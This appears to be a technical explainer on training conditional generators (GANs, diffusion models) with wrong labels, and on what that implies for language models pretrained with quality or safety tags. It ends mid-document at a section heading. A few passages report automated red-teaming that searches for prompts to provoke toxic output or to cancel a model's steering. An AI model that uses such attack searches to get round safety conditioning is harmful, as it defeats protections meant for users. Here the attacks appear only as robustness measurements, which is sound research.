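# Noise-robust conditional generation in GANs and diffusion models, and what it implies for language models pretrained with tags

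## What is a tagged language model, and what is a wrong tag?

Noise-robust conditional generation means training a generative model on partly mislabelled data so that it still produces the requested class. A conditional generator takes a label, such as "cat", and produces a new example of that class. It learns to do this from labelled examples, and in most large datasets some of the labels are wrong. Since 2018, researchers have developed several methods for image generators to learn the correct classes from such data. A related problem arises for language models whose developers put a short label, or tag, before each training passage so that they can later use the same tag to prompt the model for text of the same kind. A whole training corpus is too large to tag by hand, so developers use a classifier, which gets some of the tags wrong.

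### Next-token prediction, with and without a tag

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position the model then estimates how probable every token in its vocabulary is, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these estimates, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

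Pretraining, the long first phase of training on a large corpus, adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum as large as possible. To write, the model samples a token from its predicted distribution, appends it and repeats. The training objective favours imitation of whatever the corpus contains. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that internet text contains much that people would rather not see imitated, such as insults, private addresses and falsehoods.

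Putting a tag c at the front of the text changes each term of the sum to log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The network and the loss stay the same, and the tag is one more token that every later prediction can depend on. After enough examples, the model has in effect learned one distribution of text per tag, and a user chooses among them by supplying the tag first.

To see what this buys, take the illustration that Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give. Suppose the corpus mixes Wikipedia and Reddit, and write h for the tokens so far and f for the source. A model without tags has to guess the source from h, and its prediction is a blend:

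p(next token | h) = Σ_f p(next token | h, f) · p(f | h)

A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt raise p(Reddit | h), and the model starts writing like Reddit. If f is an input, the second factor drops out, and the prompt no longer determines which source the model imitates. This example assumes that the tags are correct. If some Reddit pages carried the Wikipedia tag in training, the distribution the model learned for "Wikipedia" is partly Reddit, and no choice of tag at generation time can remove that part.

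### Conditional training with "good" and "bad"

*CTRL*, a 2019 model by Keskar and colleagues, was trained on documents that began with control codes such as the source domain, according to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). The main example here comes from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), where the tag stands for a judgement of quality. Their models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is very small by today's standards.

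In their procedure, conditional training, a reward model (any program that scores text) scores every segment of every document. A segment is a sentence in ordinary prose and a line in Python code. If the score reaches a threshold, a "good" token goes in front of the segment, and otherwise a "bad" token does. The researchers leave about 1% of the sentences untagged because this slightly improved the model's general ability. They then train the model with the ordinary loss over tags and text together. At generation they put the "good" token first, and on two of their three tasks they also set the probability of both tokens to zero for the rest of the output.

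Each of the three tasks had its own scorer. Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. Scrubadub counted items of personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Pycodestyle, a style checker, counted violations of PEP8, the Python style guide.

The average toxicity score over 4,096 samples was 0.0141 for a model with standard pretraining and 0.0011 for the tagged model. Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores. Conditional training was the only method on the Pareto frontier in all three tasks, meaning that no other method beat it on both the score and closeness to GPT-3, their proxy for general ability. Filtering, which deletes low-scoring documents, produced cleaner Python but reduced capability more on two of the tasks. When another language model wrote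 prompts to provoke bad output, the tagged models scored up to ten times better than standard ones on toxicity and personal information. Their scores still worsened with every round of attack and had not leveled off after ten.

Early tagging also worked better than late tagging. For personal information, where a lower score is better, the model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013. Models with standard pretraining followed by finetuning with feedback scored 0.0018 when the finetuning covered 1.6 billion tokens, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last 300 million or so.

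These are good results, but the researchers measured them in a way that hides the effect of wrong tags. They scored the samples with the same programs that had assigned the tags. An offensive sentence that Detoxify misses receives the "good" token in training, and when the model later writes a similar sentence, Detoxify misses it again and the sample counts as clean. So the 0.0011 measures how well the model learned Detoxify's classes, not how well it learned what a person would call offensive.

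The threshold is a second difficulty. For toxicity it was 0.00056, apparently on the scale of Detoxify's probabilities, so a sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic would get the "bad" token. If the probabilities are even roughly calibrated, almost all sentences just above the threshold are harmless. A threshold this low keeps the "good" class clean but fills the "bad" class with harmless text, which may well be a sensible tradeoff for someone who will only ever ask for "good" text.

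### Tagged pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Much larger models have since been trained with tags. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a released model with 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for each token. A readable line before each training example gives its content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict this line along with the text. After that, the line stayed in the context but was excluded from the loss, because the researchers hypothesized that the model had already learned to use it.

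A document's language or source is fairly easy to record correctly, but its quality is harder. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter language model grade documents on five criteria, including expertise and factual density, and turned each document's grades into one of five labels from "low" to "high". A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with labels on only its mathematics and code documents averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 without labels. Using short written critiques instead of labels worked somewhat better.

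Starting from an existing checkpoint, Cui and colleagues labelled either the whole training mixture or only the 15% of it where they expected quality grades to be most meaningful. The average scores were nearly equal, at 53.2 and 53.1. They attribute this to the grades being noisier and less well calibrated on ordinary web text, which dilutes the benefit. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of noisy grades from that of other differences between web pages and mathematics. Full labelling also did far better on one mathematics benchmark and far worse on another. Finer labels do seem to help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a model trained with detailed metadata matched a 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens, while coarse metadata made no noticeable difference.

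*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses tags for safety, as Korbak's group did. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text in which a warning token was inserted at random places in passages that a classifier had scored as unsafe, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length. The decoding procedure looks one token ahead, computes how probable the warning token is after each candidate continuation, and discards the half of the candidates where it is most probable. After the finished model was finetuned further on harmless mathematics problems, attacks on it succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on raw data. Only part of this reduction came from the tag, since rewritten web text, examples of refusals and material on ethics had already lowered the rate to 20.0% without it.

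Castillo and colleagues used the most tags, with 844 in a 3-billion-parameter model. Instead of writing a list by hand, they found the tags by grouping features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate signals. The tags enter through their own encoder, which the text stream can read but not alter. The model kept 92% of its steering score after an automated search for prompts that would cancel the steering, compared with 26% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a comparable open model steered by an instruction in its prompt.

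Here the tag records activity inside another network, and a written description of each unit comes afterwards. The descriptions match the activity only loosely. When the researchers chose units by matching a sentence against the descriptions, the resulting settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to the settings they had fitted from examples (1 would be a perfect match). A learned correction raised this to 0.41.

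### GANs and diffusion models

The methods for coping with wrong labels come from two families of image generator. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator takes a vector of random numbers and a label, and outputs an image. The discriminator takes an image and a label, and estimates the probability that the pair came from the training data rather than the generator. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better distinguish the two sources and updating the generator to produce images that the discriminator misjudges. Ideally, training ends when the generator's images for each label have the same distribution as the training images with that label, so the discriminator can do no better than chance.

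A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training a program takes an image x and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε to give z = αx + σε, where α and σ set how much of the image survives. The network receives z, the noise level and the label, and estimates the original image. Under a squared-error loss the best possible estimate is the average of all the images that could have produced z, each weighted by its probability, written E(x | z, label). From this average follows the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest:

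∇ log p(z | label) = (α · E(x | z, label) − z) / σ²

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and takes many small denoising steps, each of which relies on the score.

GANs, diffusion models and tagged language models therefore have different losses but the same target, the distribution of examples given the label in the dataset. None of the three losses depends on whether that label is correct.

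### The vocabulary of wrong labels

The clean label y is the class an example really belongs to, and the observed label ỹ is the class recorded in the dataset. The clean label depends on what the designer wants the tag to mean. If the tag marks breaches of a style guide, the checker's verdict almost always matches y. Toxicity is a human judgement that a classifier only approximates, so ỹ and y can often differ.

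The transition matrix T lists how often each kind of error happens. Its entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example of true class i carries the observed label j:

T(i, j) = P(ỹ = j | y = i)

Each row sums to 1, and a perfect tagger has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix describes the tagger. Someone who looks at a tagged corpus faces the opposite question, namely what an example with a given tag really is, and the reverse matrix S answers it. With π(j) for the share of class j in the corpus, Bayes' rule gives

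S(i, j) = P(y = j | ỹ = i) = π(j) T(j, i) / Σₖ π(k) T(k, i)

S(i, j) is the fraction of examples with tag i that belong to class j.

Under class-conditional noise, the chance of an error depends only on the true class, so every bad document is equally likely to be tagged good, whatever it contains. In symbols, P(ỹ | y, x) = P(ỹ | y), so T describes the noise completely. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance also varies with the example itself, and T gives only the average over each class. A text classifier presumably misses a veiled insult more often than a crude one, which is a reason to suspect that the noise in document tags is instance-dependent.

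Label errors can also be symmetric or asymmetric. Symmetric noise spreads errors evenly over the wrong classes, so with K classes and an error rate of r, each wrong label has probability r/(K − 1). Asymmetric noise favors particular wrong classes, usually similar ones, as when cats are mislabeled as dogs but seldom as trucks, or when a grader confuses "medium" with "medium-high" more often than with "low". With only two tags, each passage has just one possible wrong tag, so noise is asymmetric when the error rate differs between the two true classes. Designers sometimes choose this asymmetry. Maini and colleagues ran two safety classifiers and kept whichever score indicated greater risk, in order to miss as little unsafe text as possible. This lowers the share of unsafe passages that go unflagged but raises the share of safe passages that are wrongly flagged.

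### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of the documents in a corpus are bad. The tagger passes 30% of the bad ones as good and marks 5% of the good ones as bad. The "good" row of T is then (0.95, 0.05) and the "bad" row is (0.30, 0.70). Out of 1,000 documents:

| | Tagged "good" | Tagged "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Truly bad | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

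The rows of this table come from T. To get S, read down the columns. Bayes' rule does the same thing with proportions:

P(bad | tagged "good") = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.030 / 0.885 ≈ 3.4%

P(good | tagged "bad") = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.70) = 0.045 / 0.115 ≈ 39%

The tagger errs six times as often on bad documents as on good ones, yet the "good" tag is far more reliable than the "bad" tag because most documents are good. A 5% error rate on good documents puts 45 of them among the 115 tagged "bad", while only 30 of the 885 documents tagged "good" are bad. The effect grows as the bad class shrinks. If only 1% of the corpus were bad and the tagger's error rates stayed the same, about 0.3% of the documents tagged "good" would be bad, and about 88% of those tagged "bad" would be good. S therefore changes a great deal between the two cases even though T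 does not.

The 39% matters if the developer uses the "bad" class for anything, such as a decoding rule that discards continuations likely to attract a warning token, because that rule will discard harmless text too. It may matter little to a developer who only generates with the "good" tag. The 3.4% is still a concern if the bad documents are dangerous and the model writes millions of pages.

A generator that matches its training data would reproduce both figures, returning a bad document about once in every thirty requests for a good one. Nothing in the corpus marks which 30 of the 885 are bad. The developer may know or be able to estimate T, but T only gives the tagger's error rates and doesn't identify which documents have wrong tags. Can a model trained on only the observed tags still learn the clean classes?

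## What does a generator learn when some labels are wrong?

When some labels are wrong, a generator trained in the ordinary way learns the noisy conditional distribution, which is the distribution of the examples that carry a given observed label. This distribution is a mixture of several clean classes. This follows from the loss functions of GANs and diffusion models, and measurements on both broadly agree.

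### The mixture formula

Take all the training examples with the observed label ỹ and sort them by their clean label y. A fraction S(ỹ, y) of them belongs to class y, so

p(x | ỹ) = Σ_y S(ỹ, y) · p(x | y, ỹ)

This holds for any kind of label noise. If the noise is class-conditional, the formula becomes simpler. The cats recorded as dogs are then a random sample of all cats, and they look no more like dogs than other cats do. Once y is known, ỹ adds no information about x, so p(x | y, ỹ) = p(x | y) and

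p(x | ỹ) = Σ_y S(ỹ, y) · p(x | y)

In the 1,000-document example, text tagged "good" has the distribution 0.966 · p(x | good) + 0.034 · p(x | bad).

With ten classes of equal size and 40% symmetric noise, S equals T. Images labelled "cat" are 60% cats and about 4.4% each of the other nine classes. Suppose instead that the noise is asymmetric, so that 40% of trucks carry the label "automobile" and no other labels change. The label "truck" is then clean, since only trucks have it. The label "automobile" covers 40 trucks for every 100 automobiles, so 29% of its images are trucks.

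Wrong labels do not change the images in a dataset. If we average the mixtures over all the observed labels, weighting each by its label's frequency, we therefore get back p(x), the distribution of all images regardless of label. An ideal generator trained with some wrong labels would still produce the right overall distribution of images, but some images would appear under the wrong label.

### Why ordinary training leads to the mixture

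In a conditional GAN, take one pair of an image and a label, and let a be its probability in the training data and b its probability under the generator. The discriminator's output D contributes a · log D + b · log(1 − D) to its objective, and this is largest when

D = a / (a + b)

Against this discriminator, the generator's loss is smallest when a = b for every pair, so that D is ½ everywhere. The training pairs contain observed labels, so at this point the generator's images for "cat" have the same distribution as the training images labelled "cat", including the mislabelled dogs. Generating only cats for that label would increase the loss, because the discriminator could then identify any dog labelled "cat" as coming from the real data. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (Thekumparampil, Khetan et al., 2018) calls a conditional GAN trained this way the "Biased GAN".

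A diffusion model learns the same distribution through its squared-error loss. Its best estimate is an average over training images with the observed label, so it learns E(x | z, ỹ) instead of E(x | z, y). Substituting this average into the formula for the score gives ∇ log p(z | ỹ), the score of the noisy-label distribution. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim et al., 2024) gives the proof, which follows directly from older results on score matching. A sampler that follows these scores from pure noise to a finished image therefore draws from p(x | ỹ).

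Both arguments describe the optimal solution to the training objective, for a network that is flexible enough and fully trained. A real network could do better than the mixture, for instance by failing to fit the rarer wrong labels, or it could do worse.

### How to measure class control

To test this, researchers usually take a dataset with reliable labels and deliberately corrupt them, so they know both the transition matrix and the true class of every image. They most often use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes of equal size.

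The most common measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. A pretrained image network called Inception turns each picture into a vector of features. The FID compares the mean m and covariance matrix C of these vectors for real (r) and generated (g) images:

FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower FID is better. FID doesn't take labels into account, so a generator that produced perfect pictures but assigned the labels at random would still get an excellent score. Class-wise FID (CW-FID), which some papers call intra FID, is computed for each class between the images generated for that class and the real images whose clean label is that class, then averaged over the classes.

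CW-FID is not very sensitive to low rates of label error. With ten equal classes and symmetric noise at rate r, the mean feature vector for a label moves 10r/9 of the way from the mean of its own class to the mean of all classes. The first term of the FID squares this distance, so 4% noise adds a hundredth as much to that term as 40% noise.

Two other scores use a classifier. GAN-test measures how accurately a classifier trained on real images classifies generated ones, and it comes closest to directly counting wrong classes. GAN-train measures how accurately a classifier trained on generated images and their requested labels classifies real test images. Na and colleagues report GAN-train under the name "classification accuracy score".

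GAN-train also falls when the generated images lack variety, but it can stay high despite a lot of label noise. Na and colleagues trained an uncorrected diffusion model on the MNIST handwritten digits with 20% symmetric noise. According to the mixture formula, one in five of the digits it generates should not match its label. A classifier trained on those digits still reached 94.3% accuracy on real ones, compared with 98.6% when the diffusion model's training labels were clean. For each label, the wrong digits are spread over nine classes, and the correct ones outnumber them.

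The classifier used for GAN-test must be trained on clean labels, because otherwise it could learn the same errors as the generator. Suppose that 70% of dogs are labeled "cat" and 70% of cats are labeled "dog". A classifier trained on these labels would classify most dogs as cats, so if the generator produced a dog when asked for a cat, the classifier would usually count it as correct. Similarly, if CW-FID were computed against images grouped by observed label, a generator that exactly reproduced the mix of cats and dogs under each label would get the best score.

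Thekumparampil and colleagues used one judge that was 99.2% accurate on clean MNIST and another that was 92.3% accurate on clean CIFAR-10. Each judge's mistakes limit the score that even a perfect generator could get.

### Measurements on GANs

Thekumparampil and colleagues found that the uncorrected GAN often produced the wrong class on both datasets. They write that its accuracy on MNIST was about 1 − α, as expected. But they define α as the share of training labels that are correct. Because the noise was symmetric over classes of nearly equal size, the mixture formula gives an accuracy of about α. They probably wrote the noise rate where they meant the accuracy.

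In *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada (2018) tested four GAN designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have ten and a hundred classes, at noise rates from 0.1 to 0.9. For symmetric noise, they replaced labels with uniformly random ones at the given rate. The random label may be the true one, so on CIFAR-10 a noise rate of μ leaves 1 − 0.9μ of the labels correct. For asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, they relabeled trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swapped the cat and dog labels.

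They compared conditional GANs with auxiliary-classifier GANs, or AC-GANs. The discriminator in an AC-GAN receives only the image. A separate classifier learns to predict the label from the image, and the generator's loss falls when this classifier assigns the requested label to the generated image.

For conditional GANs, class control fell almost linearly as symmetric noise increased, with a correlation of −0.989 between the noise rate and GAN-train, averaged over the four designs. The decline was also nearly linear under asymmetric noise, where the scores for one design, SN-GAN, give correlations of −0.999 on CIFAR-10 and −0.995 on CIFAR-100. For AC-GANs, the correlation was −0.846 under symmetric noise and −0.976 under asymmetric noise.

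A correlation measures how close the decline is to linear, not how steep it is. At a noise rate of 0.9 on CIFAR-10, the conditional SN-GAN had a GAN-train score of 14.5 under symmetric noise and 51.0 under asymmetric noise. The scores differ mostly because asymmetric noise affects fewer labels, leaving five of the ten observed labels clean.

We can check the mixture formula more directly with the GAN-test scores. The table compares the percentage of correct images that the formula implies, averaged over the ten labels, with the scores that Kaneko and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The conditional GAN uses SN-GAN and the AC-GAN uses CT-GAN, two of the four designs.

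| Noise rate | Symmetric: formula | Conditional GAN | AC-GAN | Asymmetric: formula | Conditional GAN | AC-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.0 | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 91.7 | 87.1 | 77.3 | 91.0 |
| 0.5 | 55.0 | 38.5 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 78.8 |
| 0.7 | 37.0 | 23.2 | 86.7 | 73.6 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
| 0.9 | 19.0 | 13.1 | 40.9 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 62.7 |

Under asymmetric noise, the conditional GAN scores between 88% and 90% of the formula's value at every noise rate. We would expect this if the generator had learned the mixture and the judge misclassified about one picture in ten.

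Under symmetric noise, the conditional GAN fell further below the mixture formula's prediction, and the gap was widest, at 16.5 points, when the noise rate was 0.5. Its images also got worse, with the overall FID rising from 11.0 at a noise rate of 0.1 to 14.8 at 0.9, whereas under asymmetric noise it stayed near 11. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity of symmetric labels disturbs the training of GANs that fit their data closely. Thekumparampil and colleagues also found that the uncorrected GAN produced worse images. The mixture formula does not imply any loss of image quality, so this looks like a problem of GAN training in addition to the wrong classes.

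Kaneko and colleagues also measured the distance from the generated images to the training images with the same *observed* label, using symmetric noise on CIFAR-10. The distances supported their view that conditional GANs fit the noisy labels while AC-GANs resist them.

### Does memorisation explain the difference?

The AC-GAN scores far better under symmetric noise than one would expect from the share of correct labels. At a noise rate of 0.7, only 37% of the training labels are correct, yet the judge accepts 86.7% of the images. Kaneko and colleagues attribute this to how networks memorise labels. Earlier studies found that large image classifiers can fit even random labels but tend to learn simple patterns first. Symmetric noise spreads mislabelled cats over all the other labels at random, so a classifier can fit the wrong labels only by memorising individual images. It learns the clean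 labels first, which helps the generator. Asymmetric noise has a simple pattern, for example when only dogs are mislabelled as cats, and the classifier fits it easily. A conditional GAN has no classifier and fits whatever labels it receives.

This is plausible, but the AC-GAN's loss could produce much the same result without any difference in memorisation. If the classifier has learned the noisy label probabilities exactly, it gives an unmistakable picture of class y the label ỹ with probability T(y, ỹ). A generator asked for ỹ then lowers its loss by drawing the class most likely to get that label, and nothing in the loss requires it to mix classes in the proportions of S. At 70% symmetric noise, a picture of a cat has a 37% chance of the label "cat" and a picture of any other class has a 7% chance, so the generator does best by drawing cats when asked for a cat. At 90% noise, where the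 AC-GAN's score collapses, the chances are 19% and 9%, so the advantage of drawing cats is much smaller.

When cats and dogs exchange labels 70% of the time, 30% of the pictures labelled "cat" are cats and 70% are dogs, so dog is the most likely class for that label. In Kaneko and colleagues' experiments, the judge classified 35.6% of the pictures the conditional GAN generated for "cat" as cats and 55.9% as dogs, which is fairly close to the mixture. For the AC-GAN, the figures were 13.4% and 83.9%. A preference for the most likely class would make dogs more common than they are among the training pictures labelled "cat", but memorising the noisy labels would not do so by itself. The AC-GAN also scores above the 87.1% expected from the mixture at an asymmetric noise rate of 0.3, where the true class is still the most likely one for every label. The experiments were not designed to separate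 the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

### Measurements on diffusion models

Na and colleagues repeated the test with a modern diffusion model. Their symmetric noise always moves a label to a different class, so a noise rate of 40% leaves 60% of the labels correct. These are the results for the uncorrected model on CIFAR-10:

| Symmetric noise | FID (lower is better) | CW-FID (lower is better) | GAN-train (higher is better) |
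|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.92 | 10.23 | 77.7 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 16.21 | 66.8 |
| 40% | 2.07 | 30.45 | 47.2 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 48.94 | 29.7 |
| 80% | 2.22 | 72.51 | 9.9 |

Even when four out of five labels are wrong, the overall FID hardly changes, but CW-FID becomes seven times as large. The model still produces good images, but the labels no longer control their class. This is close to what the mixture formula implies, because the wrong labels leave p(x) unchanged. At 80% noise, the correct class is still the most common for each label, at 20% compared with about 9% for each other class. Even so, a classifier trained on the generated images does no better than random guessing among ten classes.

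Anyone who monitored only the overall FID of such a model would therefore miss the problem almost entirely. For comparison, Na and colleagues tested an uncorrected GAN at 40% symmetric noise and measured an FID of 14.93 and a CW-FID of 53.26.

Asymmetric noise at 40% did less damage on CIFAR-10, with a CW-FID of 15.18 and a GAN-train score of 69.0, again because half of the classes keep clean labels. On CIFAR-100, the researchers moved labels in a circle within groups of similar classes, so every class was affected. GAN-train fell from 39.5 to 23.5 at the same noise rate, and symmetric noise lowered it to 15.4. Symmetric noise also raised the overall FID from 2.51 to 3.36, a more noticeable increase than on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, which Kaneko and colleagues considered too few for a reliable class-wise FID.

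### Real labelling errors

The label errors in all of these experiments are artificial, but those in Clothing1M are real. The dataset contains a million pictures from shopping websites in 14 classes, and only about 62% of the labels are correct. Kaneko and colleagues trained GANs without noise correction on these images and, separately, on 50,000 images from a smaller set with clean labels. The GANs trained on the larger, noisy set learned more about what clothes look like but less about which class each garment belongs to. With the noisy set, the AC-GAN's FID improved from 6.8 to 4.4, but its GAN-train score fell from 56.6 to 49.5. The conditional GAN's FID improved from 12.0 to 9.4, and its GAN-train score fell from 53.9 to 48.6.

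They then trained on both sets together, repeating the clean images until they made up a third of the data. This recovered roughly half of the lost GAN-train score in both models, and the FID stayed well below that of the models trained on clean images alone.

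## How do noise-robust GANs recover the clean classes?

In 2018 two research groups found much the same way to train a conditional GAN on noisy labels and still recover the clean classes. Thekumparampil and colleagues called their version RCGAN, for robust conditional GAN, and Kaneko and colleagues called theirs rcGAN. Both methods also corrupt the labels of the generated images, which requires knowing the transition matrix T in advance. The idea comes from AmbientGAN, a framework for learning from damaged images. It applies the same known kind of damage to the generated images before the discriminator compares them with the training images.

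### Corrupting the generated labels

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. A program draws a clean label y, choosing each class as often as it really occurs in the data.
2. The generator turns y and a vector of random numbers into an image.
3. The program draws a noisy label ỹ from row y of T. If 4% of the cats in the dataset carry the label "dog", about 4% of the images generated for "cat" get that label too.
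4. The discriminator receives the image with ỹ, and it also receives real images with their observed labels. It never receives y.
5. Both networks update as in an ordinary GAN.

After training, the user supplies a clean label and skips the corruption.

The first step requires the clean class frequencies, which can be calculated from T and the observed frequencies. In the earlier example, 11.5% of the documents carried the tag "bad". If b is the true share of bad documents, then 0.70b + 0.05(1 − b) = 0.115, which gives b = 10%.

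With ten equal classes and 40% symmetric noise, 60% of the real images labelled "cat" are cats. If the generator always draws the class it is asked for, then after the corruption in step 3, 60% of the generated images labelled "cat" are cats too, and the discriminator finds no difference. If the generator has instead learned the noisy mixture, as an ordinary conditional GAN would, it draws a cat only 60% of the time when asked for one. Step 3 then mixes the classes a second time, so only about 38% of the generated images labelled "cat" are cats. The discriminator can detect this shortage, so the generator lowers its loss by drawing cats more often when asked for them.

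### Why it is enough to match the noisy data

Write p(x, y) for the probability of image x with clean label y in the real data, and g(x, y) for the same probability under the generator. If the noise is class-conditional, the noisy version of p is

p̃(x, ỹ) = Σ_y p(x, y) T(y, ỹ)

The same formula turns g into g̃, because step 3 uses the same matrix. Against the best possible discriminator, the generator's loss is smallest when g̃ = p̃. For any image x, put the differences g(x, y) − p(x, y) into a row vector d(x) with one entry per class. Since the noisy versions match,

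d(x) T = 0

If T is invertible, multiplying both sides by its inverse gives d(x) = 0, so the generator's clean distribution equals the real one for every image and class. Kaneko and colleagues give this proof for rcGAN.

The two-tag example shows the same thing with numbers. For a document x,

p̃(x, good) = 0.95 p(x, good) + 0.30 p(x, bad)

p̃(x, bad) = 0.05 p(x, good) + 0.70 p(x, bad)

These two equations in two unknowns have exactly one solution, in which p(x, good) = (0.70 p̃(x, good) − 0.30 p̃(x, bad)) / 0.65.

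The argument fails if T has no inverse. With two tags, this happens when both rows are the same: the tagger passes good and bad documents equally often, so the tag carries no information. With more classes, it can also happen when the rows differ. Suppose a grader's label probabilities for "medium" documents are the average of those for "low" and "high" documents. An even mix of low and high documents then gets the same distribution of labels as medium documents, so a generator could swap one for the other without changing the noisy data.

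The clean classes can be recovered even when most of the labels are wrong. If cats and dogs exchange labels 70% of the time, the labels are still informative, and a method that is given T can undo the exchange. At exactly 50%, the rows of T for cats and dogs are identical, so the labels no longer separate the two. The proof requires the correct T, class-conditional noise, flexible networks and training that reaches the optimum.

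One could instead train an ordinary model on the noisy labels, then invert the matrix T to separate the mixtures. *Model enhancement and personalization using weakly supervised learning for multi-modal mobile sensing* (2019) derives such an estimator and warns that the result may not be a proper probability distribution. The inverse contains negative numbers, so a small error in one estimated mixture can make the answer negative for some x. Inversion is also a problem for GANs because they produce samples rather than probabilities, and one set of images can't be subtracted from another. RCGAN avoids both problems because it only applies T in the forward direction.

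### How noise amplifies errors

No real generator matches the noisy data exactly, so it matters how far a small remaining mismatch can put the clean classes off. Thekumparampil and colleagues answer this for the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Their bound is

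noisy distance ≤ clean distance ≤ ‖T⁻¹‖∞ · noisy distance

‖T⁻¹‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of T⁻¹. The bound follows from the proof above because d(x) = d̃(x) T⁻¹, where d̃(x) is the vector of noisy differences, and multiplying by T⁻¹ can increase the sum of absolute values by at most a factor of ‖T⁻¹‖∞.

For ten classes with uniform flips, let a be the share of correct labels and b = (1 − a)/9 the probability of each particular wrong label. The inverse of T has (1 − b)/(a − b) on the diagonal and −b/(a − b) everywhere else. Adding up the absolute values in a row gives

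‖T⁻¹‖∞ = (1 + 8b)/(a − b) = (17 − 8a)/(10a − 1)

The factor is 1.9 when 70% of the labels are correct, 7.3 at 30% and 64 at 12.5%. At 10% it is infinite, because every class then receives each label equally often. For the two-tag tagger the factor is also about 1.9, and the row for "bad" determines it.

This is a worst case over all possible errors, although some pairs of distributions reach it. If the generator has the right overall distribution of images and only assigns them to the wrong classes, the noisy distance under uniform flips is exactly a − b times the clean distance. A generator that gets every class wrong has a clean distance of 1. Its noisy distance is 0.67 with 70% correct labels, which a discriminator should easily notice, but only 0.028 with 12.5% correct labels. In the second case, the whole correction depends on detecting that a picture of a cat is labeled "cat" 12.5%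 of the time and "dog" 9.7% of the time.

The error bounds for classifiers in *Multiclass Learning from Noisy Labels for Non-decomposable Performance Measures* (2024) similarly depend on a norm of the inverse matrix.

### Which discriminator to use

Total variation assumes a discriminator that can represent any function. A real discriminator is a network of limited size trained on a limited sample, so Thekumparampil and colleagues also prove the bound for a more realistic distance. This distance is the largest gap in average score between real and generated pairs that any discriminator in a chosen family can produce. The same factor applies only if, roughly, for every D(x, y) in the family, the family also contains any function that replaces the score for each label with a weighted combination of the scores for all labels, where the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.

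The projection discriminator, which other researchers had already introduced for ordinary conditional GANs, meets this condition. Its score has two parts:

D(x, y) = v_y · ψ(x) + v · ψ′(x)

Here ψ and ψ′ are feature vectors that the network extracts from the image. The first part compares the image with the label's vector v_y, and the second scores the image regardless of the label. Combining the scores for several labels only replaces v_y with a combination of their vectors, so the result is still a projection discriminator, as long as training keeps the vectors' entries within a fixed limit.

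Some restriction of this kind is necessary. Thekumparampil and colleagues show that for nearly any two distributions and any invertible T, some family of discriminators can barely distinguish the noisy versions even though the clean versions differ substantially. A generator trained against such a family could generate the wrong classes undetected. The proof uses specially constructed families, so it does not show that ordinary discriminators perform this badly.

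With a finite sample, ‖T⁻¹‖∞ also multiplies the sampling error. The number of examples the theorem requires grows roughly with the inverse square of the allowed error, so training with 30% correct labels would need about 15 times as much data as training with 70% correct labels to give the same guarantee.

### Permutation errors

When Thekumparampil and colleagues first tried their method, some generators learned clean classes but attached them to the wrong labels, for example drawing almost only dogs for "cat". They call this a permutation error. When the noise matrix T is known and invertible, the proof allows only one optimum, so the error must come from training that gets stuck. The error is a more serious threat when T is unknown, because a generator with permuted classes fits the noisy data perfectly if the rows of the estimated matrix are permuted to match. *Clusterability as an Alternative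 to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that K classes may allow K! such solutions, or about 3.6 million for ten classes.

The remedy is a permutation regulariser. Before GAN training, a separate classifier learns to predict the observed label from real images. The regulariser then penalises the generator when this classifier does not assign the requested label to the generated image. The classifier learns from noisy labels, but as long as each class carries its own label more often than any other, the penalty pushes the generator to match labels to the right classes. If cats and dogs exchanged labels 70% of the time, it would push the generator to swap them. In their experiments, Thekumparampil and colleagues used the penalty only in RCGAN-U, which learns the matrix during training, and not when the matrix was known.

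### Forward correction and rAC-GAN

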